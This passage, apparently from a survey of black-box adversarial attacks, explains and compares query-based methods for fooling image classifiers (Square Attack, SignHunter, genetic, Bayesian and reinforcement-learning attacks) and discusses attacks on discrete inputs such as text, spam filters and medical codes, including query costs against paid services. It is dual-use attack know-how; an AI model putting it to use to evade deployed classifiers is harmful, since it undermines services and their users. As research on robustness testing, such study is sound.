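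SignHunter, from Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, searches over the same signs but tests them in groups. The attacker starts with all values at +ε, flips all the signs at once, then each half, each quarter and so on, keeping every flip that lowers the margin. When all the values in a region need the same sign, one query can set them all.

On the four blocks, the first pass starts with all plus, which gives 0.06. Flipping all four gives 0.18, which is worse, so the attacker undoes the flip. Flipping A and B gives 0.14, which is also worse, but flipping C and D gives 0.02, so the attacker keeps that change. Of the four single flips, only switching C back to plus helps, lowering the value to 0.01, and the pass ends after 8 queries. A second pass finds the successful pattern on its fourth query, when the attacker flips A.

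Zheng and colleagues classify Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's SignHunter as gradient estimation, because the signs that lower the margin are an estimate of the gradient's signs. But the attacker proposes a pattern of changes at the edge of the budget and keeps it if it lowers the margin, as in Square Attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported that Square Attack was 1.8 to 3 times as query-efficient as SignHunter in untargeted ImageNet tests.

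### Breeding candidates

All the attacks described so far keep one current image and can get stuck when no single change improves it. A genetic algorithm keeps several candidates and combines them. GenAttack (Alzantot et al., 2018) uses a genetic algorithm, mainly for targeted attacks.

In each generation, the attacker queries the model with every new candidate and ranks the candidates by how close the model is to giving the wanted answer. The best candidate passes to the next generation unchanged. To make each of the others, the attacker picks two parents, favouring higher-ranked candidates, and takes each pixel value from one parent or the other. The attacker then adds small random changes and clips the result to keep the perturbation within the allowed size.

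In the four-block example, suppose one parent has only B at +ε, with a margin of 0.08, and the other has only C at +ε, with a margin of 0.09. A child that takes B from the first parent and C from the second has a margin of −0.01, so the attack succeeds without setting A to +ε.

Most children in a genetic attack do not improve on their parents, but the attacker still has to query every one. On an easy image, a simple search would have succeeded without these extra queries. Keeping a population makes more sense for hard targeted attacks, where a single candidate is more likely to get stuck.

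### Predicting which query will help

Bayesian optimisation uses more computation to reduce the number of queries. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (Shukla, Willmott and colleagues, 2019), the attacker first tests five random patterns and fits a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model assumes that similar patterns produce similar margins. For any untried pattern, it predicts the margin and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.

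The attacker then looks for the pattern with the highest expected improvement. If m* is the lowest margin found so far and M(δ) is the uncertain margin of pattern δ, the expected improvement is

$$\mathrm{EI}(\delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(m^*-M(\delta),\,0)\big].$$

Expected improvement counts only results better than m*, so an uncertain pattern can be worth testing even if its predicted margin is worse. Suppose the best margin so far is 0.10. One pattern has a predicted margin of 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and another has a predicted margin of 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the predictions follow normal distributions, the expected improvements are about 0.011 and 0.031. The attacker would test the second pattern because it has a reasonable chance of being much better, then refit the statistical model and choose again.

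Bayesian optimisation works badly with many unknowns. Shukla and colleagues note that earlier attacks using it as their main method had handled only small problems, such as a spam filter with 57 input features. Their own attack on ImageNet models searched for patterns on coarse grids of 48 to 972 values, then enlarged each pattern to full size by copying each value across a block of pixels.

With fewer than 200 queries allowed, Shukla and colleagues reported success rates similar to or better than those of existing attacks, with up to 80% fewer queries. However, their comparison came shortly before Square Attack, which averaged only 31 queries on VGG-16-BN, a model they also attacked. Their results therefore don't establish that Bayesian optimisation is the better choice, even when queries are scarce.

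Fitting a standard Gaussian process to n results also takes roughly n³ operations, so one fit to 10,000 results takes 125,000 times as much work as a fit to 200. Saving queries may not save much money either. At Clarifai's old price, 200 queries cost 48 cents. Bayesian optimisation makes sense mainly when a service would block or notice the attacker after a couple of hundred queries.

### Which search works best?

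BlackboxBench (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 score-based attacks under one protocol, but did not include GenAttack or the Bayesian attack. Its untargeted ℓ∞ tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, with a perturbation budget of 0.03 and up to 10,000 queries per image.

Against ResNet-50, Square Attack and SignHunter led their groups in speed and final success rate. Nearly every attack eventually succeeded on most images, so the attacks differed mainly in how many queries they needed. The rankings stayed the same when Zheng and colleagues repeated the test on five random sets of 1,000 images.

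Success rates depended heavily on the size of the perturbation budget. At 1/255, the smallest possible change to an 8-bit colour value, the parsimonious attack succeeded on 27% of images and Square Attack on 31%. At 32/255, every method reached 100% except NES, which reached 79%. MCG, the surrogate-assisted attack that came first overall, did no better than Square Attack at 1/255, also succeeding on 31% of images.

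They also resized the images and found that all the attacks failed more often on small ones. A smaller image makes a gradient estimate more accurate, but it also gives the attacker fewer values to change, each still limited to the same amount.

Surrogate-assisted attacks lead at ordinary budgets, but how well that lead holds in other settings depends on the surrogates. *TransferBench*, a 2025 benchmark, argues that researchers have tested attacks that use groups of surrogates under overly optimistic conditions, without properly considering which surrogates the attacker has or how robust the target is. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested BASES, which adjusts the weight of each surrogate according to the target's replies. Against the most robust models, its success rate rose from 1.26% to 12.55% when the surrogates included recent robust models. Square Attack doesn't have this problem because it uses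 no surrogates.

In a newer comparison, *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) tested SimBA and Square Attack alongside their own new attack. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet, again with a limit of 10,000 queries. They attacked only images the model had classified correctly, and their query counts cover only successful attacks.

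| Target model | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| Inception v3 (ImageNet) | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| Inception v3 (ImageNet) | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |

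Square Attack did best on every measure, and by a much wider margin on the larger ImageNet images. The ℓ∞ budget probably favors it somewhat, since SimBA is designed to limit the ℓ2 norm of the change. Still, the results are strong evidence that Square Attack remains a good baseline seven years after it appeared.

A small group of difficult images raises Square Attack's average query count. On Inception v3, the hardest 5% of images took 2,779 queries on average, roughly three-fifths of all the queries the attack used on that model.

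### Do these searches favour convolutional networks?

Inception v3 and ResNet are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter responds to a pattern in a few neighbouring pixels. Thin stripes can disturb these filters all over the image at once, and a square whose pixels all shift in colour by the same amount affects many neighbouring filters in the same way. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which cuts the image into patches of 16×16 pixels and compares every patch with every other. There is less reason to expect stripes or randomly placed squares to work well against it.

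Krone and colleagues believe that the striped start, which predates vision transformers, works poorly on them. The median query counts fit this explanation. Square Attack needed 102 queries on ViT-B/16 compared with 31 on Inception v3, while SimBA, which has no striped start, needed fewer on ViT-B/16. If the stripes rarely succeed by themselves, the attacker loses many of the early successes that keep the median low.

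But Square Attack's mean was slightly lower on the transformer, and its success rate was slightly higher. Even if the stripes are a poor start there, the squares that follow evidently work well. The two models also differ in image size and accuracy, and either difference could affect the medians.

The BlackboxBench results also suggest that network type does not fully explain which models are hard to attack, since two of the harder ones, ConvNeXt-T and Inception v3, are convolutional. Zheng and colleagues instead point to the decision boundaries, which looked smoother and less fragmented in the harder models. An image in one of those models has fewer other classes nearby, so any search has to move further to reach one.

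Krone and colleagues did not test the striped start separately. A direct test would run Square Attack on several convolutional networks and several transformers, once with stripes and once with a different random pattern, keeping everything else the same. If replacing the stripes raised the median on the convolutional networks but not on the transformers, the explanation would be much more convincing.

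## What does reinforcement learning add, and what does training cost?

Square Attack and SimBA propose changes by fixed rules, which stay the same from one image to the next even if earlier results showed which changes tend to work. With reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its proposals based on how earlier ones turned out. But this training also takes queries, sometimes millions, and the better proposals may never save as many queries as the training used.

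### An attack as a series of decisions

Researchers call the learning program an "agent" and each change it tries an "action". The "reward" is a number that measures how well the action worked. *Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on image classifiers in these terms.

The state is the information the agent has before it acts, which here is the altered image so far, x_t, its correct class, y, and the target model's scores for that image. In each action, the agent picks three of the image's values and changes each by at most 0.01. The attacker then computes the reward from the scores the target model returns. The policy, π_θ(a | s), gives the probability of choosing action a in state s, where θ denotes the weights of the neural network that computes this probability. An episode is one attack on one image, and it ends when the target model misclassifies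 the image or the agent runs out of steps.

This setup is a Markov decision process, so the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Most target models fit this description because they score each image independently, but a service that checked for suspicious sequences of queries would not.

Domico and colleagues tried two rewards. Let f(x) be the margin, with any negative value counted as zero. In the first design, Max Loss, the ℓ2 size of the total change may not exceed 0.5, and the reward is the fall in the margin:

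$$r_{t+1}=f(x_t)-f(x_{t+1}).$$

The agent proposes a change, and the attack trims it to the budget and queries the target once. The attack keeps the change only if f falls; otherwise, the reward is zero.

The second design, Min Norm, has no fixed budget. The agent instead loses reward when the altered image moves farther from the original x₀:

$$r_{t+1}=c\,\big[f(x_t)-f(x_{t+1})\big]+\big[\|x_t-x_0\|_2-\|x_{t+1}-x_0\|_2\big].$$

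Here a change stays if this sum is positive. The weight c sets how much a lower margin counts relative to a smaller change, and the main experiments used c = 1. Raising c made the agent fool the model more often and distort the images more, which is consistent with the formula. At one point Domico and colleagues mistakenly describe a large c as favouring small changes.

Max Loss is the same keep-or-undo search as in the previous section, except that an agent proposes the changes. The search undoes any change that fails to lower the margin, so the agent has less room to plan than one might expect from reinforcement learning. It can't make a change that hurts now and helps later, but it can learn to propose changes that work more often.

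### Learning from rewards that come later

An action's own reward may not tell the whole story, because the action also affects what the agent can do next. Reinforcement learning therefore judges an action by its return, the sum of all the rewards that follow it, with later ones discounted:

$$G_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\gamma^2 r_{t+3}+\dots$$

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Domico and colleagues used 0.99, so a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37% of its value.

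Discounting gives a Max Loss agent a higher return for lowering the margin sooner. Without it, every successful attack would have the same return, because the decreases in the margin would add up to f(x₀) whether the attack took 50 queries or 5,000.

REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, applies the log-derivative identity from the section on gradient estimation to whole episodes. An episode's probability is a product of the probability of the first state, the policy's probability for each action, and the probability of each state that follows. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, in which only the policy's terms depend on θ. The attacker can therefore compute the derivative without knowing anything about the inside of the target. An action can't affect rewards that came before it either, so each action needs only its own return:

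$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

J is the expected return from the start of an episode. The attacker runs some episodes, averages the expression in brackets and moves θ a little in that direction, which makes actions with high returns more likely. Many programs leave out the factor γ^t because it gives late steps very little weight.

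The cat, dog and fox example from the first section can show the calculation. The margin starts at 0.32, change A lowers it to 0.09, and change C then takes it below zero. Change B raises the margin, so the search rejects it. With γ = 0.9, two possible episodes give these returns:

| Changes tried, in order | Rewards | Return from the first action |
|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.23, 0.09 | 0.23 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.311 |
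| B, A, C | 0, 0.23, 0.09 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.23 + 0.81 × 0.09 = 0.280 |

Starting with B wastes a query, but the return is still positive because the later actions worked. If the attacker ran only the second episode, REINFORCE would make B a more likely first choice. Over many episodes, A would become the more likely first choice because its return is higher, but the difference is small, so this could take a lot of queries.

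The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average return from that state. With a baseline of 0.295, A gets a weight of 0.016 and B gets −0.015, so even a single episode moves the policy in the right direction. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the gradient on average, because the vectors ∇ log π average to zero under the policy.

REINFORCE can work with very crude rewards. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) describes an attack that makes a text classifier perform a different task, even when the classifier returns only labels. The policy generates a complete sequence of tokens as input to the classifier. The reward depends only on whether the resulting label is correct for the new task, and is −1 if it is wrong.

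### Getting more out of each query

The REINFORCE formula averages over episodes from the current policy. Once the attacker changes θ, the old episodes come from a different policy, so strictly speaking each update needs new ones. Discarding the old episodes wastes queries when every step requires one.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses each batch of episodes several times. To correct for the change in policy, it computes how much more likely the new policy is to choose the same action,

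$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

and then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\kappa,\,1+\kappa)\,A_t\big)\big].$$

A_t is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action did than a second network, called the value network, predicted for that state. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − κ and 1 + κ. Suppose κ is 0.1 and an action with a probability of 0.20 did better than expected. Raising its probability then improves PPO's objective only up to 0.22. Without a limit like this, repeated passes over the same batch could carry the policy so far from the one that produced the data that the data would no longer be much use for evaluating it. Domico and colleagues made ten passes over each batch before collecting another.

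Soft actor-critic, from Haarnoja and colleagues (2018), keeps old results for much longer. It stores them in a replay buffer and uses them to train a critic, a network Q(s, a) that predicts the return of any action. The policy, or actor, then learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

The second term is an entropy bonus, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. It stops the agent from settling on one kind of change too early, and α sets its strength.

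Because the attacker owns the critic, they can calculate its gradient exactly and use it to improve the actor many times without querying the target. The critic is in effect a small surrogate model trained on the target's outputs. If its predictions are wrong, the actor will learn changes that score well with the critic but have no effect on the target.

### One policy for many images

An attacker can train a new policy for each image and then discard it (a per-input policy), or train one policy on many images and keep it (a reusable policy). Only a reusable policy can apply what it learned on one image to the next.

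Domico and colleagues trained reusable policies with PPO against a ResNet-50 classifier, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for training and 5,000 others for testing. On the test images, the Max Loss agent succeeded 75% of the time with a median of 515 queries, and the Min Norm agent succeeded 85% of the time with a median of 647. Results on the training images were nearly the same, so the policies generalized to new images.

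On training images, untrained policies that made random proposals succeeded on 59.1% under the Max Loss rules and 60.7% under the Min Norm rules. Trained agents reached 75.0% and 86.6% on the same test. Most of the success therefore evidently comes from the keep-or-undo search, and training adds 16 to 26 percentage points. Training also reduced the median number of queries from 1,001 to 554 for Max Loss and from 961 to 608 for Min Norm.

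Domico and colleagues then compared the agents with Square Attack on a stream of 5,000 images, and the agents learned as they went. The table shows one average for the two agents and another for two versions of Square Attack with slightly different budgets.

| Attack | Success rate | Median queries | Mean ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 69.1% | 784 | 0.425 |
| Agents, first 100 images | 65.6% | 1,279 | 0.361 |
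| Agents, last 100 images | 82.2% | 831 | 0.411 |

By the end of training, the agents succeeded 13.1 percentage points more often than Square Attack, with changes of about the same size. Their median query count was still 6% higher. This counts only successful attacks, though, and the agents' additional successes were probably on harder images, which would raise the median.

In 2026, Domico and colleagues published a longer version in the Findings of CVPR, a computer-vision conference, with more target models and a second dataset. Its best result was on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, where a learned policy attacking VGG-16 succeeded on 65% of images and Square Attack on 48%. But the policy made larger changes, with an average distortion of 0.42 compared with 0.30. At equal distortion the success rates were 60% and 48%, which reduces the policy's lead from 17 percentage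 points to 12.

On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B/16, the policy succeeded less often than Square Attack, at 28% against 31%. The fixed-budget agent used at most 91 fewer queries per attack than Square Attack, on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, and in two of the six tests it needed more. Together, the two versions give fairly good evidence that a trained policy can succeed more often than Square Attack on some models, but little reason to expect it to need far fewer queries.

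### Distorting some patches and restoring others

A Max Loss agent can undo an earlier change only if it happens to pick the same pixel values again and move them back. RLAB, an attack from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, makes undoing earlier changes part of every action. *Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023) first used the attack with random noise, and *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) extended it to other distortions.

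RLAB divides the image into patches, usually 2×2 pixels. Each step has four parts:

1. Measure how far the correct class's score would fall if each patch received some noise, and how far it would move if the attack removed noise already there.
2. Rank the patches in two lists, with the best ones to distort at the top of the first and the best ones to restore at the top of the second.
3. Let the agent choose two numbers: how many patches to distort from the first list, up to eight, and how many to restore from the second, which must be fewer.
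4. Make both changes and query the model with the result.

The reward is the shift in probability away from the correct class, divided by the increase in ℓ2 distance. The lists already determine the pixel positions, so the agent doesn't have to choose among thousands of them. This leaves few enough actions for Sarkar and colleagues to use a dueling DQN, which estimates the return of each action and normally takes the one with the highest estimate. Once the model misclassifies the input, a final clean-up removes any unnecessary noise.

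In 2025 tests on ImageNet, Sarkar and colleagues reported a 100% success rate against ResNet-50 with an average of 178 queries, compared with 99.8% and 401 queries for Square Attack.

These query counts almost certainly measure different things. An image of 224×224 pixels contains 12,544 patches of 2×2 pixels, so measuring each patch separately takes 12,544 queries at every step. The experiment allowed only 3,500 queries per image, so neither that limit nor the average of 178 can include these measurements. The 178 is probably the number of steps, which the 2023 paper does not distinguish from queries in the phrase "steps/queries". If every measurement counted as a query, 178 steps would take about 2.2 million queries.

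Sarkar and colleagues call the measurements inexpensive because a graphics processor can run them in parallel. That is fair for developers who test a model on their own hardware, and RLAB suits them well. They can replace the noise with blur, lower brightness or dead pixels and test how each affects the model. The same attack would be far too expensive for an outsider who pays per query.

The two-part action also lacks a clean test. Comparing the trained agent with one that chose its two numbers at random, using the same ranked lists, would show how much the learning adds. It could add rather little, since the lists already contain the most useful information.

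### Does the agent respond to the situation?

*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of test that RLAB needs, but for an attack that uses only the model's output labels. The attack starts with an altered image that the model already misclassifies. It then restores groups of values to their originals for as long as the label stays wrong, so few values differ at the end.

Restoring values in large groups works well at first, when many of the changes are unnecessary. Later, a large group will usually contain a change that the attack still needs, so restoring it makes the model's label correct again. The agent therefore chooses how to group and order the values before each round. It has seven options, such as restoring the smallest changes first in large groups, or favouring values that it restored successfully before in small groups.

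The agent chooses among seven options rather than individual pixels, and the sizes of the groups depend on how many changed values remain. The options therefore mean the same thing on images of any size, and the agent can apply what it learns on one image to the next. An action such as "restore group 12" would refer to different pixels each time, so experience with it would be useless.

Zhou and colleagues trained an agent on 40 images, then froze it and tested it on a fixed set of other images, where it cut the median number of changed values from 165 to 23. The attack became significantly worse when they hid the state from the agent or gave it shuffled states. These controls show that the agent's choices depend on how the attack is going, which no fixed schedule could imitate, whereas the random policies in Domico and colleagues' tests show only that training helps. The controls are good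 evidence that reinforcement learning can add something to an attack when the best kind of move changes along the way.

### A new policy for every image

RIBA, which Krone and colleagues compared with SimBA and Square Attack, takes the per-input approach, learning from scratch on each image. Because it needs no earlier training on the target, its query counts are directly comparable with Square Attack's.

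RIBA adapts soft actor-critic. Its policy consists of a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour pattern. In each round, the attack draws a pattern δ from the normal distributions these define, uses ε tanh δ to keep every value within the budget, and queries the model. On ImageNet, it enlarges the pattern first. The reward is the logarithm of the highest wrong-class score minus the logarithm of the correct-class score, and the attack succeeds when the reward rises above zero.

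Every proposal starts from the original image, so the state never changes. Each episode ends after one step, so the return equals the reward, discounting has no effect, and there is no sequence of actions to plan. Krone and colleagues removed the state from both the actor and the critic.

The remaining method is close to NES, which also moves a Gaussian distribution according to the scores of samples from it. NES uses each batch of scores for one step and then discards it, while RIBA keeps all its scores and updates the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times after every query. The critic has only one hidden layer of six units, so this training is practical even though the attacker has to repeat it for every image.

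The next table compares RIBA with Square Attack on the three undefended models. In the last column, as in the first section, each failed attack counts as the full 10,000 queries.

| Target model | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries | Mean with failures charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 | 107 |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 | 147 |
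| Inception v3 (ImageNet) | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 | about 317 |
| Inception v3 (ImageNet) | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 | about 260 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 | 311 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 | about 214 |

RIBA clearly outperforms Square Attack on ResNet-18, but does worse on both the mean and the median on Inception v3. On ViT-B/16, RIBA has the lower median, which Krone and colleagues emphasise, but its mean is 52% higher. The mean matters more to an attacker with many images, so Square Attack is the more efficient choice for them on both ImageNet models.

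Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA's settings on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, then reused them on ImageNet with one adjustment for Inception v3's larger images. Some of RIBA's lead on ResNet-18 may come from that tuning.

Krone and colleagues argue that RIBA is better on difficult images. On Inception v3, RIBA needed an average of 2,069 queries for the hardest 5% of images, about a quarter fewer than Square Attack. Learning plausibly helps most on images where early guesses fail. But on ViT-B/16, RIBA has a lower median query count than Square Attack and a much higher mean, so it must have spent more queries on the harder images. The advantage therefore seems to depend on the model.

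Krone and colleagues changed one setting at a time in tests on ResNet-18, and their results suggest that the reward mattered more than the heavy reuse of old queries. Taking the logarithms out of the reward raised the average from 107 to 579 queries, while cutting the actor updates from 120 to 20 per query raised it only to 120 queries.

RIBA can also test several patterns before it learns from any of them. With batches of eight, it needed an average of 24 batches, or about 192 queries. Batching saves time if a service accepts many images at once but responds slowly, though it raises the bill by about 80% if the service charges for each image.

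### When does a reusable policy pay for itself?

Suppose training takes T queries, the ordinary attack takes q₀ queries per image and the trained policy takes q₁. The training has paid for itself after

$$n=\frac{T}{q_0-q_1}$$

attacks. If the trained policy saves nothing, it never does.

In Domico and colleagues' work, the policy did best on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, where it saved 91 queries. Training took 1,200 PPO updates. Each step the agent takes between updates requires one query, but the ten passes over each batch require no more, so T depends on the number of steps between updates.

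The table gives three possibilities. The first is 2,048 steps, the default in Stable-Baselines3, the software that Domico and colleagues used. The 2025 version of their paper lists 4,096 steps and 32 copies of the task running in parallel. The last two rows assume these settings applied to all 1,200 updates, treating 4,096 first as the total across all copies and then as the number for each copy.

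| Steps between updates | Training queries | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2.5 million | about 27,000 |
| 4,096 in total | 4.9 million | about 54,000 |
| 4,096 in each of 32 copies | 157 million | about 1.7 million |

Stable-Baselines3 normally counts steps for each copy, so the last row is the most likely one if the 2025 settings still applied. Even the first row is discouraging, because 27,000 attacks is nearly three times the number of images in the CIFAR-10 test set. At Clarifai's 2018 price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, training would cost about $5,900 in the first row and $377,000 in the last. These estimates assume that each attack saves 91 queries on average, a figure from the most favourable of six tests.

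The calculation slightly overstates the agent's overhead, because its training queries also produce adversarial examples. In the 2025 experiment, the agents fooled the target on about two-thirds of the first 100 images. An attacker who can use those examples should count only the queries beyond what Square Attack would have needed. Even with that adjustment, the policy compared poorly with Square Attack in this experiment, because the agents' median query count was higher at both the start and the end of training.

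Even if a trained policy doesn't save enough queries to justify its training, an attacker might still want it if it succeeds on an important image where Square Attack fails. But they could also use the training queries to run Square Attack for much longer, or several times with different random squares. A fair comparison would give both attacks the same total number of queries, including those used for training.

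The attacker's policy may still work after a provider updates its model, but if it doesn't, the attacker has to train again. RLGPA improved after only 40 images, which suggests that training doesn't always take millions of queries. However, its agent has only seven actions to learn about, while the agents of Domico and colleagues have to learn where in an image to make changes.

Domico and colleagues suggest training the policy on a surrogate model first, as another way to avoid using target queries for training. If what the policy learned carries over, it would save queries from its first attack on the target. But an attacker with a good surrogate could also use a surrogate-guided attack such as MCG, which outperformed Square Attack in BlackboxBench at ordinary query budgets, so the trained policy would have to beat that kind of attack.

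## Why are discrete inputs harder to attack than images?

The attacks described so far rely on a property of images: a pixel can become very slightly brighter, and any combination of such changes is still an image. Sentences, medical records, programs, graphs and table rows lack this property. They are structured discrete inputs, made of symbols from a finite set (words, diagnosis codes, instructions) arranged under rules. An attacker can replace, insert or delete a symbol, and the perturbation budget becomes a maximum number of edits.

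### Every step is a jump

ZOO estimated slopes by moving a pixel value by 0.0001, but there is no equally small step from one word to another. An attacker can still replace "good" with "fine" and query the model to see exactly how the margin changes, but this result gives little information about the effect of any other replacement.

When a small change to an image raises the margin, SimBA can try the opposite change, which usually lowers it. Orsini, Bao and colleagues (2022) point out in *AdvCat* that categories have no natural order. Replacing a word with "fine" has no opposite change to try next, so each alternative needs its own query. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on records of computer intrusions. Each record had 20 steps, and each step was one of 1,103 actions. Testing every way to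 change one step in a record would take 22,040 queries.

### Points that match no symbol

A neural network first turns each symbol into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Embeddings are continuous, so a white-box attacker can compute which way to move one. But the moved embedding usually doesn't correspond to any symbol, so the attacker has to round it to one that does.

Suppose "good" has the embedding (0, 0) and its nearest synonym, "decent", has (1, 0.2). The attacker finds that the model errs at (0.4, 0.3). That point is 0.50 from "good" and 0.61 from "decent", so rounding to the nearest word restores the original sentence. If the attacker chooses "decent" instead, the input is far enough from the point that worked that the model may get the sentence right. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), first presented by Biggio and colleagues in 2013, warned that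 gradient methods pass through infeasible regions when the inputs are discrete.

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives two reasons why this goes wrong. Synonyms can have embeddings that are far apart, and a gradient describes the model only very close to the current point. Lei, Wu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing replacement words against a convolutional text classifier, changing up to 20% of the words. The table shows the attack success rates.

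| Task | Gradient chooses the replacements | Greedy search using scores | Gradient picks the positions, scores pick the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-news detection | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Spam filtering | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Restaurant and shop reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The greedy search, which needs no access to the model's parameters, succeeded two to seven times as often as the pure gradient method but took about seven times as long. The gradient evidently helps find sensitive words but is a poor guide to their replacements. The last column probably overstates how much the gradient helps, because dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, added noise to the classifier's scores. Lei and colleagues think this noise hid the effect of single-word changes, which the plain greedy search relies on.

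### Edit counts, meaning and validity

An ℓ∞ budget limits how different two images can look, but a single edit can change what a text means. If "safe" becomes "unsafe", a model is right to change its answer. Conversely, a paraphrase can replace half a sentence and keep its meaning. A small edit budget rules out such paraphrases, so it can make a model look more robust than it is. In one of Lei and colleagues' tests on reviews, changing 10% of the words fooled the classifier on about 5% of the reviews. When they first paraphrased up to 60% of the sentences, the rate rose to almost 60%.

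Attackers usually combine the edit count with validity constraints, rules that keep a changed input possible and preserve its meaning or function. Lei and colleagues allowed at most 15 replacements per word, required a minimum similarity in meaning and, in most tests, limited how much a replacement could change the sentence's probability under a language model. For medical records, *MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) counts changed diagnosis codes and replaces a code only with another from the same category of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD).

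*Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) offers a more flexible alternative by treating the attack as a search over a graph. Each point is a valid version of the input, and each link is an allowed change with its own cost. A white-box attacker can sometimes calculate a lower bound on the cost still needed to fool the model. The A* search algorithm then uses this bound as its estimate of the remaining cost, and first explores the versions with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost remaining. If the estimate is never too high, the first adversarial example A* selects is the lowest-cost one.

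Most combinations of symbols break some rule. Square Attack can start by adding random stripes to a photograph because the result is still an image, but random words don't make a sentence, and a program with a missing bracket may not run. If the rules are known, an attacker can often discard invalid candidates without spending queries on them. Orsini and colleagues replace every category with an arbitrary number to protect the data owner's privacy. This lets their search work on any dataset, but it can't exclude impossible network logs unless somebody supplies extra rules.

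Discrete inputs also differ in whether order matters. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words but mean different things, whereas five diagnosis codes from one hospital visit describe the same visit in any order. Ye and colleagues therefore treat a patient's record as an ordered series of visits, each containing an unordered set of codes. Moving a code to an earlier visit still changes the medical history. A language model can check whether a new word fits the words on either side, but a code has no neighbours within its visit, so a similar check has to use the whole set.

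### Counting one search space

Suppose a record contains 85 codes, the attacker may replace 5 of them, and each has a substitution set (the symbols that may take its place) of 10 codes. The number of ways to make exactly 5 replacements is

$$\binom{85}{5}\times 10^5 = 32{,}801{,}517\times 100{,}000\approx 3.3\times 10^{12}.$$

Testing all of these edits at 1,000 queries a second would take more than a century. Some of them may produce the same record, because codes within a visit have no order, but removing the duplicates wouldn't make the search practical.

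Greedy search avoids most of this work. The attacker tests all 850 single replacements, keeps the best, and then tests the 840 replacements at the remaining positions. Five rounds take 4,150 queries.

There is probably no fast method that always finds the best combination. Lei and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows reasonably with the size of the input. They show that a fast method for finding the best attack on every classifier would also quickly solve subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. This result concerns the worst case, and real classifiers may be much easier to fool.

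### What still works

An attacker can still compare scores and keep only the changes that lower the margin. In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) used a greedy method to reduce a character-based text classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing by changing only five characters.

The attacker can also rank positions before choosing replacements. A symbol's saliency score is the change in the model's score when the attacker removes or masks that symbol. For the 85-code record, ranking every code takes 86 queries, one for the original record and one for each version with a code removed. Testing 10 substitutes at each of the top 5 positions takes another 50, for a total of 136. The ranking can miss useful positions, because removing a code may barely change the score even when replacing it with a particular substitute would change it a lot.

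Orsini and colleagues also treat the choice of position as a bandit problem. After t rounds, the attacker chooses the position with the highest total of its average reward and

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\log t}{2T_i}},$$

where T_i is the number of times they have tried position i and α controls how much they explore. With α = 1 and t = 100, a position tried once gets a bonus of 1.52, and one tried ten times gets 0.48. A neglected position therefore gets another chance even if its first result was poor, which is useful because its effect may depend on changes made since then.

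The log-derivative identity also still works, because it differentiates the attacker's policy and not the input. Take one word with three possible substitutes that lower the margin by 0.02, 0.15 and −0.05 (the last one raises it). The policy starts by giving each a probability of 1/3, so the average reward is 0.04. If the policy uses softmax, which turns one adjustable number per substitute into a probability, the gradient for each number is its probability times its reward minus the average:

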